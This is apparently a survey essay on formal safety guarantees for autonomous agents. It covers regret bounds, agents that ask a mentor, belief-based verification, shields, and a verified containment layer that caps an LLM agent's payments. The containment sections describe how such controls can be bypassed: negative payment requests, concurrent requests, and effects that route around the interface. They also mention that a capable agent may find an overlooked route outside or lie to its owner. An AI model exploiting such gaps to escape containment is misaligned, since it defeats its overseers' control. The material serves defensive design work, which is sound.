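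Some designers apply the correction directly to actions. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), a single number sets how cautious a controller is, and the controller adjusts it according to its past losses. This bounds the average loss on every sequence, but only if the controller is "eventually safe", according to *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024). A controller is eventually safe if it has a setting cautious enough to keep average losses low, whatever happens, when it keeps to that setting for long enough. The tank has no such setting if rain can add more than the one litre per second that its drain removes. The guarantee therefore assumes something about the world, although it doesn't require a model for predicting the rain.

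Like the regret bound of Appel and Kosoy, Hedge's bound allows many disasters. If a loss of 1 stands for a disaster, the bound allows 215 more disasters over 10,000 rounds than the best option would have caused. It also assumes that the program can continue after each one. In the standard setting, the program's choices don't affect the later losses used in the comparison, so a bad round adds at most 1 to the total loss and doesn't make later rounds worse.

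*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens without this assumption with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by taking one of them, and it can't undo that choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

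Some definitions of regret don't capture such a disaster because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the states that the agent reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so it has no further regret. Other results assume that every mistake is reversible, or that someone periodically returns the agent to its starting state.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that must avoid fatal mistakes can't learn by making them, so it needs another source of information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), that source is a mentor, such as a human driver supervising a robotic vehicle. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor and takes the recommended action.

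Plaut, Zhu and Russell write μₜ for the probability that the action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is then

    μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is now the value of this product for the mentor minus its value for the agent. The aim is for total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also approach zero. The agent never observes the probabilities μₜ, so it can learn about danger only from the mentor's answers.

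To use an answer more than once, the agent needs a premise that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x may be worse than the mentor's own choice there, but only by an amount proportional to the distance between the two:

    |μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot as well.

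This premise isn't enough on its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks toward zero, the agent's regret can approach 1, the worst possible value, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent takes very many of them.

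Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent asks about 1,000 of the sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and picks the wrong action in about half of them. Each of its roughly 450,000 wrong actions carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about one in 77,000.

The positive theorem therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard its policies are to learn when an opponent chooses the situations. If the situations are random enough that they don't concentrate on a few cases, the class only needs finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement.

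The algorithm uses a version of Hedge to predict the mentor's action, and asks occasional questions at random to improve its predictions. Before acting, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if there is none. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the risk from each one. Together they ensure that both the regret and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero.

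The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with irreversible states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has very high regret. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both still tend to zero.

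The mentor replaces a model of the dangers, so nobody has to list the actions that cause irreparable harm. The mentor must instead recognise them whenever the agent asks, and answer before the agent acts. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, low regret doesn't mean that the agent will avoid one. The guarantee still assumes realizability, but the candidates must include the mentor's policy rather than the true environment.

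I think local generalization is the most doubtful premise for software agents. Two delete commands can differ by one character, yet one clears a temporary folder and the other erases a disk. The premise can still hold if the description of situations places the two far apart, but the agent must then be able to measure that distance. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

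The number of questions the agent asks is another obstacle. In the 2025 theorem, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For ten dimensions and a million rounds, this expression is about 530,000, before any constant factors. The share of rounds with questions tends to zero, but too slowly to make such an agent self-sufficient in practice.

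### What a capable agent must have learned

Hedge and the mentor's pupil can both achieve low regret without a model of the environment because Hedge is compared only with the best option on a list, and the pupil only with its mentor. Doing nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals is a much more demanding standard. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can meet it must have learned a model of its environment.

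Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from every state to every other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

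    |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The calculation uses the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a button starts a machine 70 per cent of the time. The agent can aim for the machine to start at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses the first goal if k is 80 and the second if k is 60. It switches when k is about 70, so the probability can be estimated as about 0.7.

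Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such agents can be optimal without encoding any information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the whole state. It still requires a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other.

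In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose regret stays below a bound after a wide range of changes to the variables in its environment. For almost all such problems, they show how to reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions, including which variables affect which others. The model becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

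Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further.

These theorems limit guarantees of competence. In the 2025 theorem, the estimate P̂ depends only on the agent's policy, so the same policy can't be competent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ by more than the permitted errors. No fixed policy can therefore be guaranteed to be generally competent in every environment. An agent could learn about a new environment after entering it, but it would not meet the theorem's standard until it had.

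The theorems do not limit safety guarantees in this way. A controller that always keeps the drain open keeps the tank from overflowing as long as no more than one litre per second flows in. It needs no information about where the water comes from, and it would fail at almost any other task. A safety guarantee would require a learned model in this sense only if safety depended on achieving many difficult goals, as when a patient must be kept alive through unfamiliar complications.

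Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted models to make agents safer, since the models become more accurate as the agents become more capable. This could help where people can't build an accurate model themselves. However, the accuracy is poorest, in relative terms, for rare events. The table gives the largest possible error when δ is 0.1:

| True probability | Goals of up to 101 steps | Goals of up to 10,001 steps |
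|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

With goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a one-in-a-thousand event can be nearly five times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that an action wrecks the machine once in a thousand attempts. If the damage is permanent, the theorem doesn't apply, because the agent can no longer reach every state from every other.

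## Proofs that an agent acts well given what it believes

An agent with a wrong picture of the world can still choose sensibly based on that picture. Proving that it does doesn't require a model of the world, which is why the 2015 survey suggested verifying only that a system acts correctly given its own knowledge.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a working method. A safety property usually has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments". They replace it with

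    □ B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, add a condition on plans: if the agent believes that achieving something will eventually lead to harm, it never intends to achieve it.

### Beliefs that a computer can look up

These formulas require agents whose beliefs another program can read. Dennis and colleagues use belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is a stored statement that may be false, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan. The agent makes only the high-level decisions, and ordinary control software does the steering. A layer between them turns measurements into yes-or-no statements. For example, a fuel pressure reading might become "thruster broken".

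One of their agents drives on a British motorway, where cars overtake on the right. Slightly simplified, one of its plans is:

    goal:  overtake the car in front
    if:    B safe_right, B car_ahead_in_lane, not B in_rightmost_lane
    then:  change_right, wait for B changed_lane

They wrote the plans in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. The logic for stating properties has an operator for each part of the agent, including B for beliefs, I for intentions and A for the action just taken. For the motorway agent they proved

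    □(A change_right → B safe_right)  ∧  □(A change_left → B safe_left)

so the car changes lane only if it believes that doing so is safe.

### Trying every combination of beliefs

The proof comes from Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker, which is a program that examines every possible run of a system. AJPF runs the agent's actual code but has no model of the road. Instead, whenever the agent acts, a test environment supplies a random selection from a list of possible beliefs, and AJPF follows every possible selection. The lane-changing agent can receive seven such beliefs, which allows up to 128 combinations after each action. Some combinations make little physical sense. In a simpler version of the car, AJPF also tried the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

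The largest case study was a group of satellites that fly in formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster breaks. Dennis and colleagues checked these properties, among others, on a laptop:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With working thrusters, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, when one thruster may break but is always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
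| When any of three thrusters may break, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The lead agent eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

Each result depends on its own assumptions, for example that the satellite receives a plan when it requests one. The model checker found mistakes in code that the programmers had already tested in simulation and on hardware. The agent had no suitable plan for cases where it learned of a broken thruster after abandoning a manoeuvre, or where a repaired thruster broke again.

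The method still relies on some assumptions about the environment. Somebody has to list the possible inputs, which Dennis and colleagues did by reading the code of the intermediate layer. To keep the search manageable, they also assumed that new information arrives only when the agent acts, so the proof does not cover a belief that changes halfway through a decision.

### Two theorems about changing lanes

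Consider two properties of a self-driving car:

    outcome:  the car never enters an occupied lane
    belief:   the car never enters a lane it believes occupied

Suppose the sensor on the right fails and keeps reporting a clear lane while another car is alongside. The agent stores the belief that the lane is clear, moves over and hits the other car. The outcome property is now false, and any proof of it must have assumed a working sensor. The belief property is still true, because the agent never believed the lane was occupied.

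The exact wording of the belief property matters when a sensor stops reporting altogether. Dennis and colleagues proved a stricter version, in which the car needs a positive belief that the lane is safe. The table compares the two when the lane is in fact occupied:

| Sensor | Stored belief | "Never enters a lane it believes occupied" | "Enters only a lane it believes safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | occupied | car must stay | car must stay |
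| wrongly reports a clear lane | safe | car may enter | car may enter |
| sends nothing | none | car may enter | car must stay |

The stricter version prevents the crash with a silent sensor, but neither version prevents the crash with a lying one. To get from belief to outcome, an engineer has to add a premise about the sensor:

    □(B safe_right → the right lane is safe to enter)

Together with the belief theorem, this implies that the car changes to the right only when the lane is safe. The premise doesn't require the agent to recognise every safe lane, so a sensor that raises false alarms doesn't violate it. But "safe" has to mean safe for the whole manoeuvre, since another car may enter the lane after the agent has decided.

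Dennis and colleagues make this kind of argument about a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. They use AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work and the person stays still, then the robot will find the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still. All three premises are stated in the theorem, where a reader can dispute them, rather than buried in the code of a simulated world.

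For the motorway car, the physical part of the argument comes from earlier hybrid-systems verification by Loos and colleagues, who used differential dynamic logic to prove that a certain following distance prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues assume that other software correctly determines what is "safe", and show that the agent's additional goals and traffic rules never lead it to ignore the result.

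### The cost of checking a small agent

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied the method to vehicles that follow a human-driven leader in a convoy. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking one vehicle's agent took around 12 hours, and checking a whole convoy this way was infeasible. To check timing, they built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand and checked it with another tool, Uppaal, in under three seconds per property. In that model, joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

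The verified agent also lacks procedures for keeping the convoy safe when messages are delayed and for dissolving it when the delay is too long. Adding them made the program so large that AJPF could not verify any property. This is a serious gap, because late messages are a likely cause of false beliefs.

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher says that the rules of a BDI agent stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the proof methods do not scale as well. He deals with this by keeping the verified agent as small as possible and leaving tasks such as planning to other components.

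### Blame

After an accident, a belief-relative proof helps to establish what went wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster distinguish an agent that knew of a danger and went ahead from an "innocent" one whose beliefs were inaccurate. They point out that aircraft certification usually assumes a well-informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. An engineer can check the same assumption about a BDI agent.

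As a trial, they translated three of the Rules of the Air, which govern British pilots, into logic and verified that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft satisfied them. One rule requires aircraft that approach head-on to turn right. The formula for it requires that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. Because the formula covers only the agent's beliefs, the theorem could hold even if a jammed rudder kept the aircraft flying straight, as long as the agent believed it had turned right.

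Designers may be negligent even if their agent never knowingly chooses to cause harm. A car whose program cannot represent pedestrians will never believe that it is about to hit one, so it will pass any test of whether it knowingly chose to. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore treat the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate question to analyze.

### How wrong a belief may be

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) addresses both questions in one proof. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The paper cites three air accidents, with 574 deaths in total, in which failures of non-critical sensors gave the pilots false beliefs. One was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where, according to the paper, the only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of the speed sensors.

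The logic d4L adds beliefs to dL. It distinguishes the true altitude h from a perceived altitude p, which can have many possible values at once. B(φ) means that φ holds for all of these values, and P(φ) means that it holds for at least one. A learning operator L runs a small program on the beliefs without changing the physical world.

Their example is an aircraft that must stay above the ground. It climbs or descends at one unit of height per second and reconsiders within T seconds. The altimeter's error is at most ε:

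    observe:  L(p := ∗; ?(p − h)² ≤ ε²)
    control:  (?B(p > T + ε); v := −1)  ∪  (?P(p ≤ T + ε); v := 1)
    flight:   t := 0; {t′ = 1, h′ = v & t < T}

In the first line, the pilot discards any earlier belief about the altitude and then considers every value within ε of the truth. In the second line, the pilot descends only if all these values exceed T + ε, and otherwise climbs.

The safety proof combines two beliefs, B(h ≥ p − ε) from the observation and B(p > T + ε) from the test before a descent, which together imply B(h > T). The formula h > T does not mention the perceived altitude p, so its truth does not depend on what the pilot thinks, and h > T must be true. A descent of less than T seconds therefore leaves the aircraft above the ground.

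If T is 1 and ε is 0.2, a pilot at a height of 1.5 considers values from 1.3 to 1.7. All are above 1.2, so the pilot may descend. At a height of 1.3, the values start at 1.1, so the pilot has to climb, although a descent would have been safe.

Martins and colleagues' own proof limits only how far the perceived altitude can exceed the true one, which is enough for safety. But with no lower limit, the pilot has to consider arbitrarily low altitudes possible and so never descends, which makes the descent half of the theorem vacuous. The two-sided limit used above, which they give elsewhere in the paper for noisy sensors, avoids this problem, and the proof still works.

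The theorem therefore guarantees an outcome, but only for errors up to ε. If the true height is 0.9 and a faulty altimeter leads the pilot to believe it is between 1.3 and 1.7, the pilot descends and hits the ground. Martins and colleagues suggest that when the error exceeds ε, safety may depend on very cautious actions, such as flying straight and level. The proof gives the pilot no way to notice that the error has exceeded ε.

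Ordinary dL would have been enough for this example. Martins and colleagues show how to translate the example into dL by treating p as an ordinary variable that can take any value within the error limit. The translation becomes harder when a controller also acts on what it considers merely possible, and it fails for diamond formulas because a single favourable reading would satisfy the formula. In d4L, an agent can have beliefs about the world but not about other agents' beliefs, so the logic can't express that one pilot believes another has seen the aircraft.

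### Agents built on language models

All these proofs depend on an accurate, readable account of what the agent believes and how it chooses. In a Gwendolen program, the stored facts and plans are that account. A language model has no such list of beliefs, and it chooses by calculating with a huge number of learned parameters.

One response is to prevent the language model from making the final decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent for a robot's executive decisions, partly because AJPF checks the same program that will run. A language model could then propose plans for a small verified agent to accept or reject. But the agent would need a belief about whether each plan was safe, and some other component would have to supply that belief.

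Another response is to have the language model write its beliefs down. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent writes a section headed "Internal Beliefs" about matters such as its location and resources. The system translates this text into logical rules, and a solver called Clingo checks them for contradictions. If it finds any, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its answer. The written beliefs may still be false even if they are consistent. They may also have little to do with what determines the model's next action, in which case a proof about them would not cover the agent's behaviour.

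Engineers can instead keep the relevant facts outside the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes model checking in which a state consists of the agent's task, its memory and the tools it has called, with labels for facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Some systems build the model to be checked from records of the agent's plans, which may not include everything the agent could do. In others, engineers write it in advance and treat the language model as an oracle that may return any answer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks each message between bargaining agents against fixed rules as it is sent, but does not prove anything about all possible conversations.

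Facts recorded this way can replace beliefs in a theorem. For example, engineers might prove that an agent sends customer data only when the label "authenticated" is set. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the label is wrong and the agent sends the thief the data, but the theorem still holds, as it did for the car with the failed sensor. The proof doesn't depend on what the language model believed about the customer.

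## Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does

A safety proof can leave out the agent's beliefs and reasoning. The water tank proof, for example, covered any controller that respected the flow limit. If software enforces such a limit, the proof holds even for an agent that nobody understands or that is trying to cause harm. The proof still has to establish what the permitted choices can cause, which may require a model of the environment.

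### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter for an agent's actions, called a shield, from a specification and a finite-state model that over-approximates the environment. Neither input describes the agent, so the same shield works with any learning algorithm.

Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent controls the inlet valve and tries to learn to save energy. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, and users draw off up to one litre per second. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

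Because of the three-second rule, up to six litres can flow in after the valve opens before it may close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93. After the valve closes, up to three litres can drain out before it may reopen, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four.

The software finds these limits by treating the problem as a game, which has 602 states for the tank. At each step the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The software starts with all the safe states and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield permits exactly those actions that lead to a state in W.

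A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice, as a controller monitor does with its fallback. A post-posed shield can protect an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. But it has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield corrected.

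Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always permits at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and all past observations could then violate the specification, whatever the agent did next.

The guarantee ends when the real environment does something the abstraction rules out. Under the game's rules, the system then wins whatever it does, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield therefore permits every action from then on. If a fault in the water main pushed four litres per second through the valve, the shield might detect a water level the abstraction rules out and still let the agent keep the valve open. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm has the same defect when it runs out of candidate models. In both cases, the software should switch to a fallback.

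### A limit on payments

A proof can avoid modelling the environment if the specification covers only what the verified software does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program, called an agentic framework, turns that text into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney verify this program, which they call the containment layer. A boundary event is an effect the agent has on the outside through this layer, such as a file write or a payment.

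Suppose an agent may pay out at most 100 dollars in total. It can request a payment of any amount a to any recipient r, and the layer keeps a running total called spent, which starts at 0:

    request:  a := ∗; r := ∗
    layer:    if a > 0 and spent + a ≤ 100
                  then spent := spent + a; pay a to r
                  else do nothing

The two starred assignments are the whole description of the agent. Let paid be the amount of money that has actually left the account. The specification is paid ≤ 100, and the invariant is

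    J:  paid = spent  ∧  spent ≤ 100

At the start both totals are 0, so J holds. Now suppose that J holds and the agent makes some request. If the layer refuses it, neither total changes. If the layer pays, both totals rise by a and remain equal, and the layer has just checked that the new total is at most 100. This proves J → [request; layer]J, so J holds after any number of requests. One possible sequence is:

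| Request | Spent before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | paid |
| 50 | 60 | refused |
| 40 | 60 | paid |
| 1 | 100 | refused |

The guarantee holds even if the agent splits a large payment into a thousand small ones, waits a month between requests, or studies the layer's source code first, because the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its requests.

The condition a > 0 is easy to overlook. Without it, the agent could request a payment of −50, which would lower spent to −50 without returning any money. The layer would then approve a payment of 150. Trying to prove the invariant would expose this mistake, because paid and spent differ after the first negative request.

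Many harms remain possible within the limit. The agent can send all 100 dollars to a fraudster with a convincing invoice. It can buy something useless, leave the rent unpaid, or lie to its owner about where the money went. A list of approved recipients would stop payments to unknown fraudsters, but someone would have to ensure the list is correct. Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the requested action, the resulting boundary event and the state of the system. Truthfulness does not qualify, because checking it requires interpreting the agent's words.

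The proof also assumes that a payment of *a* dollars removes exactly *a* dollars from the account. A bank fee of two dollars per payment would break the limit. So would a payment that starts a subscription, since the next monthly charge arrives without a request. The layer must also process requests one at a time. Otherwise, if two requests for 40 dollars arrived together, it might check both against a total of 60 and pay both. It must also save the new total before it sends the money. If it sent the money first and crashed before saving, it would restart with a total that was too low.

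### The refinement conditions and the soundness theorem

The payment program is short enough to verify directly. For a real framework, Moon and Varshney use a simple abstract model M of the permitted behaviour and a detailed model I of the program. In each model, a step starts from a state s, takes an action a from the agent, emits a boundary event e and ends in a new state s′. A refused request emits an event that stands for "no effect". A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable.

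For the payment limit, M could store only the total, while I stores a list of all past payments. A relation R connects each total to every list that adds up to it, and a second relation Q connects the events of the two models. I refines M if three conditions hold:

R1  R relates the two starting states.
    R2  Whenever R relates s_M to s_I, and I answers action a with event e_I
        and moves to a state s_I′, M can answer the same action with an event e_M
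        and move to a state s_M′ such that Q relates e_M to e_I
        and R relates s_M′ to s_I′.
    R3  If this step of M satisfies its policy Π_M,
        the matching step of I satisfies its policy Π_I.

Suppose the list contains one payment of 60 and the agent requests another of 40. I adds the second payment to the list, M raises its total from 60 to 100, and the list still adds up to M's total.

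The soundness theorem assumes that every step of M satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions, and that I refines M. It follows that every step of I satisfies Π_I, whichever agent chooses the actions. For any run of I, R1 supplies a matching starting state in M, and R2 supplies a matching step of M for each step of I, with the same actions throughout. These steps form a run of M, so they all satisfy Π_M by the first assumption. By R3, the matching steps of I then satisfy Π_I. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so the result holds even if the agent considers the whole history before each choice or chooses at random.

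Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The AI appears in it as a procedure with a declared return type and no body, so the proof must hold for any value of that type. Programmers call this havoc. The type lists everything the agent can request. If it has no action for deleting files, the agent cannot request a deletion. If it includes "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee is stronger when the framework's designer chooses a narrower interface.

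### When every effect passes through the interface

The theorem is about events in the model, so applying it to a deployed agent requires a premise that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the verified interface, and the model must represent it as a boundary event. If the agent in the example also had direct access to the bank, the layer's total would no longer limit how much the agent could spend.

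The guarantees also require users to trust the policy, the relations R and Q, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's text into typed actions, but not the language model, its training or its instructions. The detailed model leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware faults, and no proof connects it to the running program in those respects. Since most of the bugs in verified distributed systems were in such connecting code, these parts deserve the most testing. Moon and Varshney recommend running the layer inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage if something below the layer fails.

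Effect exclusivity is a much more modest premise than an accurate world model. It concerns how one computer system is configured, which engineers can inspect and restrict, and it requires no knowledge of markets or people. Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem but only partly true of the premise, because a more capable agent is more likely to find an overlooked route to the outside, even though the route's existence doesn't depend on the agent.

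### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes carry out tasks, and the action a node emits determines which node runs next. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a given workspace folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

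The proof consists of six Dafny modules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs specific to each program. The models completed four runs in total on two example programs, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a graph. When Moon and Varshney then compiled the verified program to Python and sent it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

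A language model that has seen the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney's main setup hides the implementation from the model while it writes the safety property. The result must also pass three checks: the Dafny code must be well formed, the proof must fail when the software reduces its invariant to almost nothing, and the proof must fail when a language model inserts a plausible error.

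These checks missed one empty proof. The document-retrieval program has a list of documents that the agent may read, but the template for the safety property had fields only for files and tools. With the implementation hidden, the language model used the tool field for documents, which still produced a meaningful rule. In a comparison run where the model could see the implementation, it left the field empty because the program had no restricted tools. Dafny accepted both versions, but in the second, the rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true because the record never contained a tool call, and nothing in the proof restricted which documents the agent could read.

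This is the same mistake as adding x ≤ m to the tank's physics. Moon and Varshney propose another check, which would require each safety rule to apply to something in at least one reachable state. They also acknowledge that PocketFlow is deliberately minimal and that the next test is a framework with dozens of kinds of action.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A program that reads files from strangers faces a problem similar to the containment layer's, because an attacker may choose its input. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about such programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

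The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds generated inputs to small test programs and watches for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

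These guarantees apply within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Because the proofs are about compiled code, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, but each proof covers only one compiled program. The same library compiled for an ordinary laptop would need a separate proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, the instruction set of most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

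The proved property is also modest. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it would satisfy the specification. If a test program never calls some function in a library, the program's proof doesn't cover that function.

Nobody needs to read these proofs, which are too long for anyone to read anyway. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A language model can make any number of mistakes while it searches for a proof, because a small, trustworthy program checks the result and rejects it if it is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) made this point ten months earlier in *Prediction*, when he forecast that AI would make verification much cheaper.

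The checker does not test whether the theorem is worth proving. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In one of their examples, researchers gave an AI system the false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct answer is 45) to translate into formal logic. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false conclusion can be proved from it, just as the test ?false lets a modeller prove anything about a tank.

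Models written by AI have the same weakness. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which language models wrote formal models of existing software. These formal models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When asked to model one database's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, a language model wrote essentially the textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with the database. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into models by fixed rules instead. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

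The 123-library project is less exposed to this problem than most. All its proofs concern the same kind of property and assume the same model of the processor and operating system, so a few experts could review those premises once for all 239 programs. An agent's containment layer, by contrast, needs a separate policy for each use, and each policy must be reviewed.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

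Cryptography can help ensure effect exclusivity. Suppose the bank accepts payment orders only if the containment layer has digitally signed them, and the agent can't read the layer's secret key. The bank will then reject any payment order that reaches it by another route, unless the agent can forge a signature.

A cryptographic security proof assumes that the adversary has limited computing power but can use any strategy. For a signature scheme, the proof shows how to convert any program that forges signatures in a feasible time into one that solves a certain mathematical problem in a feasible time. If no feasible program can solve the problem, no feasible program can forge a signature. The proof assumes nothing else about the adversary, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But the problem's difficulty, called the hardness premise, is still a conjecture for the schemes in general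 use.

One such problem is learning with errors, where the task is to find a list of secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Ordinary algebra would easily solve exact equations, but it fails on ones with errors. Mathematicians study the problem using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that some lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. The most practical attacks ignore this structure, so cryptographers have treated structured lattices as equally hard to attack as generic ones. ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, both use structured lattices because they should resist quantum computers.

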